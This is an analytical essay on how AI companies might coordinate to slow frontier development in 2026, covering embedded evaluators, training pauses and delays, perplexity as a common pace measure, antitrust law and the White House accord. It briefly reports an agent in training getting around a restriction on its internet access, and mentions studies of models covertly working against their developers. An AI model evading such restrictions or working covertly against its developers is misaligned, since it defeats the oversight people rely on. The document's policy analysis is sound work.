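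Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, admitting evaluators, and did so without waiting for anyone else. This is a sensible start because evaluators could shorten the detection lag before any company has to hold back. But a company can admit evaluators and still develop at full speed, so taking this step is little evidence that it would slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should also set voluntary standards while legislators work on laws, and that evaluators would make this go better.

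OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day. He agreed on the need to pace frontier development and wrote that admitting independent evaluators "is a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Altman set no date and did not define employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Companies could still race to develop those capabilities internally under that approach.

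### Embedded evaluators as a test of matching

Altman's pledge is the clearest test so far of whether AI companies match one another, because both companies promised roughly the same thing on the same day.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso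 de empleado* (2026).

The terms seem to have improved under negotiation. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own proposed terms, which included private interviews with staff and openness about any limits on access. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, can carry out only narrow reviews and needs the company's approval to publish.

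OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several of the terms. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

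| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Promised as permanent | A first phase, lasting four months for Apollo |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Chosen to suit each assessment |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set beforehand | Apollo's terms cover confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions |
| Objections to redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

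OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he criticizes both companies, saying neither has provided full employee-like access because both have intellectual property to protect.

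The complaint against OpenAI is fair. Under an agreement on pace, evaluators most need to be able to notice training runs the company has not disclosed. METR has a reasonable chance of noticing one at Anthropic, where its staff can use internal tools and talk to employees as colleagues. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities within one selected run, but the terms give it no obvious way to discover others.

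METR works inside both companies, a small step towards the single auditor that Alaga and Schuett imagined. But according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR's team at Anthropic works under binding confidentiality agreements, and even other METR researchers cannot see its work. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. So METR can't freely tell one company what it sees at the other, and a rival may learn of a breach only when METR publishes.

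#### Whether anyone punished the shortfall

No rival appears to have punished OpenAI. Anthropic kept its own commitment and announced further restraint two weeks after OpenAI signed the agreements. Slow detection doesn't explain the lack of punishment, because OpenAI announced the agreements itself and Mowshowitz published his criticism within 12 days.

Anthropic had little to gain from retaliating, because sending METR's staff home would have damaged its own reputation without hurting OpenAI much. Altman's pledge was also so vague that OpenAI could call the November agreements a first phase. Anthropic may have been lenient, like the successful players in the noisy laboratory games, but it could equally have had no way to respond.

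Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could work without an agreement because each company wants to hire good people, but it works only for practices that applicants can see and care about. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

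### Pauses after incidents, and a delay without one

AI companies paused some of their work several times in 2026 because their systems had misbehaved. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI announced a wider pause in September after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

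Each of these companies stopped for an urgent reason of its own, not to keep a promise to a rival, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The pauses show that a frontier company can interrupt its most important work at short notice, but they don't show whether it would do so to keep an agreement if it had no urgent reason of its own.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because Amodei says no safety incident caused it. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It will wait longer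 if the improvements are not good enough by January.

Six weeks is a significant delay if, as Amodei says, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. But several things weaken it as a signal to rivals:

- Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.
- Better security also protects Anthropic's own business, so a rival can't tell how much of the delay is restraint.
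- Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, after it had begun, rather than in advance as Osgood advised.
- The length of the delay depends on Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress. A rival cannot extend it by slowing down too.

METR is well placed to confirm that the delay is real. Anthropic's investors may also help deter it from misreporting the delay, because a listed company that misleads investors about something this important risks a lawsuit. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

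A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human ability, but they did not announce a matching delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. However, Google must have trained them before it could have known about Anthropic's delay. By early December, it was too soon to say whether anyone would follow Anthropic.

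#### A fourteen-day wait

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

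Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, while Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

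The short wait is still useful as a trial. Before companies could agree on a longer one, they would have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Their evaluators would also have to learn to check compliance, because a rival couldn't see from outside whether Anthropic had waited two weeks or two days.

### A common measure of pace

Companies need a way to measure pace before they can agree on one. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published internal figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

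A language model predicts the next token, a short piece of text or code, by assigning a probability to each possibility. Its log-perplexity is the average surprise at the tokens that actually follow:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a better one would score less. OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The levels and capabilities in the table come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The third column follows from the formula, assuming natural logarithms.

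| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| The next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability, and the score has begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI almost three years at the earlier rate and would take less than five months at the recent one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment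 in research and computing power, and partly to automated research.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI systems better. Better algorithms improve the perplexity score, so this limit would account for them, unlike the compute limits discussed earlier. A developer could also watch the score during training and stop before crossing the limit, which a capability limit would not allow.

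#### How the measure could mislead

Perplexity measures progress only in pretraining. A company that had reached the limit could shift its computing power to reinforcement learning and keep improving its models without changing their perplexity score.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* mentions differences in training data and in how companies divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total surprise of 760. The one that divides the file into 1,000 tokens scores 0.76, while the one that divides it into 800 scores 0.95 and looks several years less advanced. Measuring surprise per character instead of per token would fix this tokenization problem.

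Choosing the test data is harder. OpenAI's models may be unusually good at predicting OpenAI's code, and rivals can't test their own models on code they don't have. If OpenAI published a sample of its code, rivals could train on it and get a misleadingly low score. An evaluator with access to several companies could solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret sample.

Even so, publishing the figures was a concession, as Pachocki accepts that they give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other developers. OpenAI has fallen short of Anthropic on evaluators, but it published these figures first and Anthropic has yet to match it.

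### What antitrust law does to a pact

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could count as one. AI companies face an antitrust suit filed on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay and Altman's reply. The suit's allegations are unproven, but even if it fails, it gives lawyers a reason to stop executives from discussing dates and limits with their rivals.

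A good motive may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, which treated competition itself as the danger. AI companies could argue that a limit on dangerous training differs from a ban on bidding, but they couldn't be sure of winning.

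A company can slow down on its own without making an agreement, but it takes on legal risk when it makes its restraint depend on a rival's. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which produced advertising inserts for newspapers, of using a call with investors to invite its main competitor to end a price war. An AI executive who publicly offered to delay a model if a rival did the same might face a similar accusation. The law therefore encourages unconditional pledges, even though a conditional promise would better protect the company that moves first.

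Companies cannot rely on courts to enforce a pact that courts may forbid. A company that sued a rival for racing would have to prove that an agreement existed, and courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements. The companies would have to police the pact themselves, as cartels do. But antitrust law also limits how they can punish a cheat. If several companies jointly refused to deal with one, as the medieval guilds did, that might be illegal too. Each company's only safe response would be to decide on its own to speed up.

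Congress could permit specific agreements or require every frontier company to wait. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government support, and he asked for legislation in November. Competitors may lawfully lobby for such a law together. If it passed, regulators and courts could make the companies slow down, so they would no longer need a self-enforcing agreement.

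### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

Some critics think the campaign's real purpose is legislation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let those companies shape the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports both objections.

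Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up building products on existing models would have few new duties. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they follow the rules. A company that cared only about protecting itself from competition and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for that.

The waiting period would probably narrow the gap between frontier companies. Anthropic applies it only to models that advance the frontier, so the leader has to wait while a follower catches up. Audits and evaluators are more likely to protect incumbents. They cost a small company a larger share of its income than Anthropic, and a start-up would have to begin paying for them just as it became a serious competitor. A public auditor that charged according to a company's revenue would reduce the incumbents' advantage.

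The critics' suspicion also makes cooperation between the leading companies harder. A rival that believes Anthropic wants to slow others down for profit will treat each concession as a tactic. Anthropic's delay is better evidence against that suspicion than its arguments for regulation, because the delay slowed only Anthropic.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that develop frontier models committed themselves to four layers of control:

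- internal controls that monitor what models can do and keep them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that each company can choose its own auditor and testing methods. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law, so the companies would still take a legal risk by using them to discuss how fast to develop AI.

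The accord concerns supervision, like the first of Amodei's steps. The two have begun to overlap, since OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of its compliance with the accord. The accord does not limit the pace of development, so a company could keep every commitment in it while training larger models as fast as possible.

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House then announced dates for some of the commitments (CNA, 2026). The dates make it easier to tell when a signatory has broken one of those commitments.

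| Commitment | Date | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | Having no team or no auditor on that date |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Making no announcement |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Having no standards, though a company could adopt weak ones |
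| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Hard to say, because the companies only "will aim" to do this |

Anyone can see whether a company has made an announcement, but only insiders and the auditor can tell whether its controls work. A company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can look for another auditor. Even an incident would not show outsiders whether the controls work. If a model broke into an outside system, the company could say that its controls had failed despite its best efforts, or that they had worked because it discovered the break-in.

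It is also unclear who would respond to a breach. The White House could criticise the company or ask Congress to turn the accord into law, a possibility the text mentions. Trump has said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. But he opposes slowing development, so he may not want to penalise a leading company for anything short of a serious accident.

The other signatories have little reason to punish a violation. If Meta hired no auditor, Google would not hurt Meta by dismissing its own auditor. Nvidia could put pressure on an offender by refusing to sell it chips, but it would lose the sales and might be accused of an illegal boycott if it coordinated the refusal with others. That leaves enforcement to customers, investors and employees, who may not agree on what the accord required.
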